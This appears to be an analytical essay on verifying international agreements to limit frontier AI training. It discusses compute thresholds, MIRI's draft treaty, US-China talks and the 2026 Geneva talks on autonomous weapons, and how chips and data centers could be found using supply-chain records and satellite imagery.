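Supporters often compare AI chips with the material for nuclear bombs, which states have kept under international accounting for decades. Mines produce uranium ore, mills concentrate it, and enrichment plants raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, much further for weapons than for power stations. In Sastry and colleagues' comparison, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training turns data into a model of lower or higher capability.

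They admit that the match is loose, because chips do the processing rather than being processed. A chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data center is more like the enrichment plant.

With that correction, much of nuclear verification also applies to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material through declarations, serial numbers, cameras and inspections, and a similar agency could do much of this for chips. Inspectors could also use the idea of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb if it stopped complying. For AI, it would be the time needed to complete a forbidden training run.

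One advantage of the chip industry is that some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59.

Other parts of the nuclear system have no equivalent for chips. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can pick it up and inspectors can identify it by its emissions. Chips emit nothing distinctive, so a crate of H100s looks like any other crate of electronics to a border guard.

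The amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes from one decade to the next, but chip designers release faster processors almost every year. A limit on the number of chips would soon permit much more computing than its drafters intended, so proposals set limits in FLOP or H100-equivalents.

A third difference is that nearly all uses of AI chips are legal, whereas highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. An undeclared stock of the uranium is by itself strong evidence of a violation, but a warehouse with 10,000 AI chips may belong to a bank. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

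Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, Sastry and colleagues are most troubled by how easily a trained model can be copied. Someone who steals a nuclear weapon design still has to obtain the uranium, but someone who steals a trained model has the finished product and doesn't need the training compute that inspectors would monitor under an agreement.

They still take some encouragement from the nuclear record, noting that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. But nuclear controls developed piecemeal over decades, often after a crisis, and North Korea built a bomb despite them.

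### What a treaty could say

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has written out a complete treaty. Its staff believe that AI much smarter than humans, built with today's methods, would probably end in human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want governments to halt progress toward such systems until researchers know how to make them safe, which they think could take decades. Their draft, published in November 2025, divides training runs into three bands:

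- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden. So is further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must declare the run beforehand and let inspectors monitor it.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may do as they like.

The draft also requires any group of connected or neighboring chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose a limit low enough to make a forbidden run on undeclared chips impractically slow.

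Suppose a university has three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Together they exceed the limit. The government would have to register them and place them in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty's start, then update the register every 90 days. Before the university could sell a server, the government would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. The university would also need supervision to throw away a broken chip.

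Suppose the university wants to train a model with 3 × 10²² FLOP, about two weeks' work for the three servers at peak speed. Under the text of Article IV, it would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. But the article's notes describe the middle band as needing "reporting but not approval", so the drafters seem not to have settled how strict they want to be.

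The United States and China would run the system through a council on which each has a veto. The veto gives both a reason to join, but either could use it to paralyse the system. Taiwan is another complication because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States.

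The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute. The precedent the draft cites for a limit below what states already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

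They set the ceiling so low partly to allow for better training methods, which would let developers do more with the same compute. For the same reason, they would ban some AI research outright. This ban is a large addition to a treaty whose attraction is that inspectors can count chips. Research takes place mostly in people's heads and on ordinary computers, so they propose to check on it through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

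The low ceiling also makes breakout quick. At realistic training speeds, Colossus 2 could in principle perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. Developers probably could not spread such a small run efficiently over so many chips, but even a hundredth of the site would need only about two days. Inspectors who arrived after a warning would be too late, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want them to have continuous access. They decided against the alternative, destroying the chips, so that people could keep using existing AI.

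### Thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

Other thresholds are much higher, and most do not forbid anything. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models whose developers have extra safety duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting requirements above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, proposed a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*.

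The last column of the table shows how long 100,000 H100s would take to reach each threshold at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Threshold | Source | What happens above it | Main aim | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | Halt progress toward superintelligence | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification and safety duties | Manage the risks of models on the European market | 3 days |
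| 10²⁶ FLOP | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports to the US government | Keep the government informed | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre | Ban on training | Prevent AI that could replace or overpower humans | 9 to 10 months |

The two bans respond to much the same fear, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's limit would have allowed Grok 4 with room to spare, whereas Scher and colleagues want a wide margin below anything that might be dangerous. Neither Aguirre nor Scher and colleagues can derive the right number from theory. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

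The threshold in a reporting rule matters mainly because it determines who has to report. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP from a cloud company would have cost at least $100 million, though the prices and chip speeds they assume imply closer to $500 million. Only large companies spend that much. Sastry and colleagues want governments to see who is building what, to influence who gets compute, and to be able to enforce whatever rules they adopt, but they don't campaign for a particular limit. They also warn that control over compute could concentrate power and expose private information, so they would leave small users alone.

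The UN board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that rents out the chips would check for this notice before giving them access. The board compares this to banks' duty to check their customers' identities. The aim is to reduce tension between rival powers, and the board does not propose to stop anyone from training.

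Whatever number the parties choose, they also have to agree on how to count operations. Chips can perform less precise operations faster, so two developers with the same hardware can report very different totals. Under MIRI's draft, a developer would count the operations as performed and also convert them to a standard precision, then report the higher figure.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limiting compute. In September 2026 Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the alert system and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The dialogue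 would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said its purpose was for the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to try to prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The alert system was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), and senior officials contacted one another directly instead.

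Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the promise appears in no written statement from the summit. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and an inspector who tried would face the same difficulty as with drones.

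Published accounts of these meetings mention no limit on training and no inspection of data centers. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some American politicians disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but she belongs to the opposition party.

Scher and colleagues expected this, writing in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept their treaty. They proposed to work up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A working alert system could count as a first stage. The next stage would be harder because it would involve the chips, which Washington treats as an advantage to protect. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom,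 announced a declaration on securing AI supply chains against smuggling and economic pressure. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups.

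## The case that a countable input is not enough

Inspectors can count chips, but some critics argue that compute is a poor guide to the harm governments want to prevent. Others argue that the talks on autonomous weapons stalled because powerful states did not want a treaty, so a physical marker would not have led to one. Either problem could cause an agreement on frontier AI to fail, even if the other did not arise.

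### How compute came to stand for danger

Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that AI's risks to national security grow with the compute used to train large language models (LLMs). They trace this belief to research results. Developers found that language models improved predictably as they added parameters, training text and compute together. Other researchers reported abilities that appeared only in large models and were hard to predict from smaller ones. If a dangerous ability can appear suddenly at a certain size, governments will naturally look for a size limit to impose on developers.

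Ben Buchanan, a scholar of AI and national security, then argued that compute was the input that gave the United States the most lasting advantage, because few companies make advanced chips and a government can restrict their export. Gupta and Reddie do not dispute that frontier research needs a lot of compute, but they object that policymakers went on to treat compute as a measure of danger. This use of compute suited the agencies in charge, which already wrote export rules as thresholds and enforced them by licensing shipments.

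President Biden's Executive Order 14110 justified its reporting rule by the danger that AI would help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But its threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied regardless of what a model could do. A company would have had to report a huge model for translating novels, but not a small model that was good at finding software flaws. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so its drafters had recognized part of this problem.

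Gupta and Reddie think the more dangerous mistake is for a compute threshold to miss a system that poses a threat. The AI in Ukraine's drones needs so little compute that no workable threshold would cover it, and Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips weak enough to comply with American export rules. A government that monitors only the largest data centers may therefore overestimate its security.

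### The rule that Washington withdrew

Their main political example is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Department of Commerce issued on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. It gave trusted allies easy access to advanced chips, denied them to rivals, and assigned most other countries a quota of compute. It also restricted exports of the parameters of some trained models, selected mainly by how much compute was used to train them.

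Within four months, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. It cited the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. It did not discuss which uses of AI the rule had been meant to prevent. In December 2025 the administration allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, with the US government taking a share of the revenue.

Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of a written definition of what counted as turning AI into a weapon. Without one, nobody had to show that the danger had passed before relaxing the rules, and the discussion became a negotiation about markets.

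The same thing could happen to a treaty. Suppose it forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP without giving a reason. Two years later, developers ask for a limit of 10²⁷, and governments have no basis for refusing except that the old number was lower. If the treaty said it was meant to prevent models that could, for example, run a cyberattack without human help, the developers would have to present evidence that models trained with compute between the two limits could not do this.

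This is good advice for drafting a threshold, but the American episode is weaker evidence for it than Gupta and Reddie suggest. A new president took office between the two decisions and might have dropped his predecessor's rule however well it defined the harm. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty defined the missiles it banned precisely, by their range in kilometers, and the United States still left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

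### Measuring harm directly

Gupta and Reddie would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on effects. Under their definition, an AI system is weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict. It also counts as weaponized if it could serve either purpose immediately or after trivial changes, whatever its developer intended. A model that designs a workable route to a nerve agent would count, but a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to recognise tanks would not.

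The laws of war require states to review a new weapon's effects and foreseeable use as well as its physical parts. One proposal adapts this approach to AI through live benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that evaluators keep updating as models and tactics change.

Such a definition is a much better description of what governments fear than a number of operations, but it would be far harder to verify between rivals. Someone has to test the model, and China would be very unlikely to give American officials a military model to test for its ability to find destroyers. A government could also submit a weaker version and keep the better one. Testing can't begin until there is a model to test, whereas inspectors can see a large cluster before training starts.

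Compute is easy to observe but only loosely connected to harm. Capability is a much better guide to harm, but it is hard to observe, and weapon autonomy is an extreme case of that difficulty. Gupta and Reddie write about American policy, and their proposal makes more sense there than in a treaty between states that spy on each other, because a regulator can order a domestic company to open its models for testing.

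### The case against the nuclear model

The guest essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives three reasons why an agency like the IAEA would not work for AI. First, AI is not in itself a weapon, and it has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, no input to AI can be withheld as effectively as enriched uranium or plutonium. Third, AI gains value gradually, whereas a single bomb, even an old one, completely changes a state's position.

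The essay describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, a group of states that together decide who gets a material only they can supply. Such a cartel fails once outsiders can smuggle the material or make it themselves. The essay cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually match foreign manufacturers.

That is a strong argument against relying on chips to keep AI away from countries that lack it, but a much weaker one against an agreement between countries that already have it. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile numbers in 1972, neither depended on the other for parts, and each only had to be able to count what the other had built. The United States and China could make the same kind of bargain even if China produced all its own chips, as long as it opened its factories to inspectors.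 The cartel problem would return with other countries because, as Daley points out, a real agreement would need the cooperation of every state that hosts large numbers of chips or rents them out.

If AI improves gradually as compute increases, nothing special happens at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and any threshold will look arbitrary. But a state that slightly exceeds the limit gains only a slight advantage, so inspectors can miss some violations without much harm. Nuclear inspectors have less room for error because even one hidden bomb matters.

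AI Frontiers allows for one exception. A system far more capable than humans might give its creator a lasting lead, although the essay calls this idea ambiguous and unproven. MIRI's draft treaty is concerned almost entirely with such systems. Anyone who shares MIRI's fears will think a single hidden training run could matter as much as a hidden bomb, and will want correspondingly strict inspection.

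The essay argues for building on existing bodies instead, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Aviation standards work partly because airlines and airports benefit when everyone follows the same procedures. A state that has promised to stop a training run, however, may benefit from continuing it in secret. Common standards could still be useful for testing commercial models, but they would not remove that incentive.

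### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but they want regulators to use it as an initial filter to identify which general-purpose models deserve a closer look.

A developer can calculate the compute for a planned run before it starts. If the figure is above the threshold, the developer notifies the regulator, and the model goes through tests and a risk assessment, which help decide what safeguards it needs. A company with a huge translation model would have to complete some paperwork and a few tests, and could then continue. The European Union's AI Act works roughly like this. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model does not pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold.

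Using a compute threshold as a filter works well for large, harmless models but does little about small, dangerous ones, which pass through unless someone has another reason to examine them. Supporters of an agreement on frontier AI can reply that it was never meant to cover those models. Gupta and Reddie's drone example shows that a country's AI security policy cannot consist only of a compute threshold, but a limit on the most capable general-purpose models can be worthwhile even if it does not cover drones.

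Not everyone who has defended compute controls can give that reply. The United States said in 2022 that its chip restrictions were meant to slow China's military modernization, which includes the kinds of systems that need few chips. Treating compute as a filter does not support the strictest treaty proposals either. Heim and Koessler write that compute should not by itself determine what restrictions a model faces, but MIRI's draft would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of what the model could do.

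Daley's example, an agreement to declare training runs, is weaker because it does not limit their size. Each side can then use compute as a warning that the other is attempting something big. That warning can be useful even if some large runs turn out to be harmless, and the governments do not have to agree on exactly how capable a model may become.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

A countable input does not help if the major powers do not want an agreement. The best recent evidence comes from the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the CCW to produce a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable, with fifteen days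 of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for new international law. His later report, Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), follows the text through the last two days:

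- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
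- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* gives 2028 as the target. The conference therefore left a treaty possible without authorising negotiations on one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible.

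Russia resisted the most. On the first day it objected to observers such as the European Union and campaign groups taking part, which pushed much of the conference into informal sessions behind closed doors. It later rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised it to agree to negotiations of any kind. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said more diplomatically that "some delegations" disliked the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

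KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed spending five years discussing guidelines that states could choose to ignore. It is less clear how hard it fought against a stronger text. Løvold accuses it of weakening the text alongside Russia. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, cites diplomats who said that American delegates looked for a compromise while Russia acted in bad faith. An AFP report, carried in Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, cites a diplomat who said that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, however, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were sheltering behind Russia.

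Before the conference, Israel had also signalled that it was reluctant to accept binding rules. China and Iran were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The positions of Britain, France and Germany are less clear, because Antena 3 lists them among the makers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement but also reports that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were willing to consider one.

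### Whether verification played any part

Løvold describes delegates arguing about whether to negotiate, what to call the result and whether it would bind anyone, but he does not mention an argument about inspectors. Human Rights Watch (2026) blamed the earlier years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to block progress. In 2024 Altmann, who has worked on verification for decades, found it striking that verification was not yet prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons.

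In earlier arms control, governments that opposed a treaty sometimes claimed that nobody could verify it, because this sounded better than saying they wanted the weapons. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Russia did not need this excuse because it could stop the process by objecting to a single word.

This is fairly good evidence that the delegates were not held up by a problem engineers could have solved, but it does not show that verification was irrelevant. States usually discuss inspections once they have a draft ban, and the CCW talks never got that far. None of the CCW's existing protocols has an inspection system, so delegates may not have expected one. A government that doubts its rivals would obey a ban also has a reason to prefer voluntary guidelines, and does not have to state that reason in public. At least one official American body, the National Security Commission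 on AI, had said openly that such bans were unverifiable.

The history of verification also gives some support to the political explanation. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 according to how the parties checked compliance. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Satellites and sensors did not get worse after 2000, so a lack of technology cannot explain the drop. Wan and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the trust that briefly existed at the end of the Cold War.

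Their figures are rough. They produced the analysis at a two-day research event, and they list the SALT agreements among those with independent inspection, although the 1972 agreements relied on national technical means. But the drop is large enough that a few misclassified treaties would not change the overall result much.

### Markers and agreements compared

Five cases show that whether states can agree on a treaty does not depend only on whether the weapon has a marker. If it did, weapons with a marker would have treaties and weapons without one would not.

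| | States agreed on a binding limit | No binding limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear physical marker** | Silo-based missiles (1972) | Armed drones |
| **No clear physical marker** | Blinding lasers (1995), biological weapons (1972) | Autonomous weapons |

Silo-based missiles and autonomous weapons fit the theory, but armed drones do not. No treaty bans them, even though an inspector can see their weapon mounts.

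Biological weapons are the opposite case, since a fermenter, in Daley's example, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. States banned biological weapons anyway in 1972, without any inspection system, and an attempt to add one failed in 2001. Blinding lasers are similar, because the lasers armies use to measure distances and guide bombs can also damage eyes. The 1995 protocol therefore bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and an outsider may be unable to judge that purpose from the device.

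A marker does not guarantee a treaty, and states can sign a treaty without one. One counterexample is enough to establish each of these points, but five cases chosen to fill the cells of a table cannot show whether a marker makes an agreement more likely, or by how much.

The cases in the boxes also differ in ways that may matter more than the marker. Blinding lasers had little military value, and the United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty. Armed drones were useful, and governments never seriously negotiated a ban on all of them, so the case is weak evidence on whether a marker would have helped such talks. How much armies want a weapon would explain these cases at least as well as whether inspectors can recognise it.

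"Agreed" is also ambiguous, because states can agree on a treaty without the major military powers. In 2007, states frustrated with the CCW began separate talks on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. They set a deadline and allowed votes so that no single country could block the result. Wan and colleagues report that 111 states signed the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. Campaigners now want to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. They may well get one, but probably without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

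Signing an agreement is also weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, then ran a huge secret program to develop them until the country collapsed. If the table counted only agreements whose compliance the parties could check, biological weapons and blinding lasers would both move to the right-hand column. Missiles would then be the only case on the left, which fits the idea that verified agreements need a marker but is very little evidence for it.

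### A promise without inspectors

While diplomats argued in Geneva, Trump and Xi made an unwritten promise on military AI in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent's account of the promise, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The American delegation in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control but still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

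As Bessent described it, the promise requires very little. A general who orders the launch of a thousand drones that will each choose their own targets has arguably kept it, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Nobody has said what makes an operation "major" either. The two leaders may have been able to agree so quickly because their armed forces would not have to change anything.

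Such a promise can still be useful, because it gives each government grounds to complain if the other breaks it, and officials could later turn it into a more precise rule. But Bessent also said the promise would not affect the two countries' competition in AI. A promise to halt a valuable training run would affect that competition a great deal, and either government would want evidence that the other was complying.

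### How much verification is enough

How much more they would want is partly a political question. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In Gallagher's account, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable opinions but does not settle what counts as adequate. In the 1963 test ban talks, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from seismology.

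Suppose that instruments recorded 20 events in a year that could be earthquakes or explosions, and that one was a bomb test. Inspectors who visited three of the sites at random would have a 15 percent chance of picking the right one, and seven visits would raise the chance to 35 percent. If better instruments reduced the number of doubtful events to eight, the chance would be about 38 percent with three visits and 88 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Scientists can calculate these percentages, but someone still has to judge whether a 38 percent chance of being caught would deter Moscow.

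Governments can also exploit the remaining doubt. A state can weaken the signal that an underground explosion sends to foreign instruments by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. This works in principle, but its effectiveness depends on the geology, the construction of the cavity and whether the digging is detected. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all of this would go well for the cheater, while supporters assumed that much of it would go wrong. Both sides had technical arguments, but their standards for adequate verification did not follow from those arguments.

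More research did not end the argument over whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Verification was still one of the main points of dispute when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Altmann notes that the US National Academies published technical studies of the issue in 2002 and 2012, and that the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

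A compute threshold would raise the same dispute. The parties would have to decide what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. Two governments could agree that a monitoring system would catch nine out of ten forbidden runs and still disagree about whether to sign. A government that expected AI to improve gradually might accept those odds, but one that feared a rival could gain a permanent lead from a single undetected run probably would not.

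Daley worries that this could become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying will limit what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country can use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better monitoring technology may not break the circle, because it also lets the inspecting side learn more from the data it receives.

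### What a marker can still contribute

Supporters of compute verification can accept most of this and reply that a marker may be necessary even if it isn't sufficient. A marker isn't necessary for every treaty, since states banned biological weapons without one. The claim is more plausible for a treaty between rivals who both want what they are giving up and would suffer badly if the other cheated. Such states have generally insisted on some way to check, but they have sometimes accepted intrusive inspection instead of a marker, as they do with nuclear material.

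The missile talks fit this narrower claim, since they succeeded only after missiles had become easy to tell from space rockets and so could be counted. But by then both countries also had a reason to stop adding missiles. The Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and Daley notes that some agreements on strategic weapons rested partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons.

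Counting chips could provide a way to verify a frontier AI agreement, but it could not make states want one. Autonomous weapons currently lack both a means of verification and the political will for a ban. Even if Russia and the United States decided tomorrow that they wanted a ban, their negotiators would still need a way to tell an autonomous drone from a remotely operated one.

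## Whether all the relevant chips can be found

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training, inspectors would first need to know where the chips are, because a developer could use chips the inspectors didn't know about for a forbidden run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this job into tracking new chips from the factory and finding the chips that companies bought before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. After comparing eight sets of proposals, they conclude that inspectors could track new chips at almost any compute threshold, but that hidden chips become much harder to find as the threshold falls.

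### New chips and chips already sold

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Inspectors would follow each chip to a monitored data center. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else and stop production at any factory inspectors could not monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, since nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is a large omission because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

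Most existing chips would enter the system through government declarations. Suppose a manufacturer's records show that it sold 100,000 chips to companies in one country, and the government declares 93,000. The other 7,000 may have broken, been shipped abroad or never been installed, or they may be in a secret data center. Inspectors would have to account for as many as they could and then search for the rest. If tracking of new chips worked, inspectors would only have to do this once, because the hidden stock could not grow.

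Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also have more confidence in tracking chips than in searching for secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow, covert sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors could start without new technology by visiting data centers, counting the chips, and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

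### What outsiders can count

Epoch AI's public estimates give some idea of how complete such a list could be. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, some of them unknown. It had located the data centers housing 15 percent of the total.

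Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. These are rough estimates of computing power, not counts of physical chips. One of Google's newer chips counts as 2.3 H100s, so an inspector would find fewer chips than the total suggests.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips each company owns from financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not trace individual chips by serial number, and its estimates do not cover where the chips are. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges for the number of chips sold span about a factor of two.

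Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Public data are not accurate enough to support so tight a bound. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), a mistake over Oracle's chips had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents until April 2026, which is roughly the size of the bound itself.

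Inspectors could go beyond public data, because Nvidia and the other manufacturers know what they shipped, and a few large customers bought most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Declarations from those five would therefore cover most of that capacity, but they would miss the chips that would most worry an American inspector.

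In November 2025, Epoch AI had located 15 percent of the relevant chips. It was tracking 13 large American sites, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 percent, across 86 sites, and on 6 November it put its coverage at 45 percent. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 78 percent, mainly because nobody outside the industry knows the exact total. By the end of November it was tracking 99 sites.

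Epoch AI, a small research institute, has therefore located roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity without inspectors, subpoenas or spies. But most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce their data centers and file public permits for them. The result shows that sites are easy to find when their owners don't mind being found.

### What satellites and power records can detect

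Researchers usually learn of a site in some other way first, then confirm it with satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in the county, searched images of the area, and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly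 matched the figure in a permit document. Its estimates of computing power supply are usually less accurate, but it believes that 80 percent of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. In images from June 2025, the first building was complete and its fans left colored streaks, a sign they were turning, so the researchers judged that it was running. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei had not hidden the site, and construction began with an official ceremony.

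Smaller sites are harder to recognise because their cooling is less unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt for each H100 and the equipment around it.

| Size of site | Power | Usual cooling | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger commercial buildings |
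| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of all commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would attract attention. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter container with nothing on the outside to identify it.

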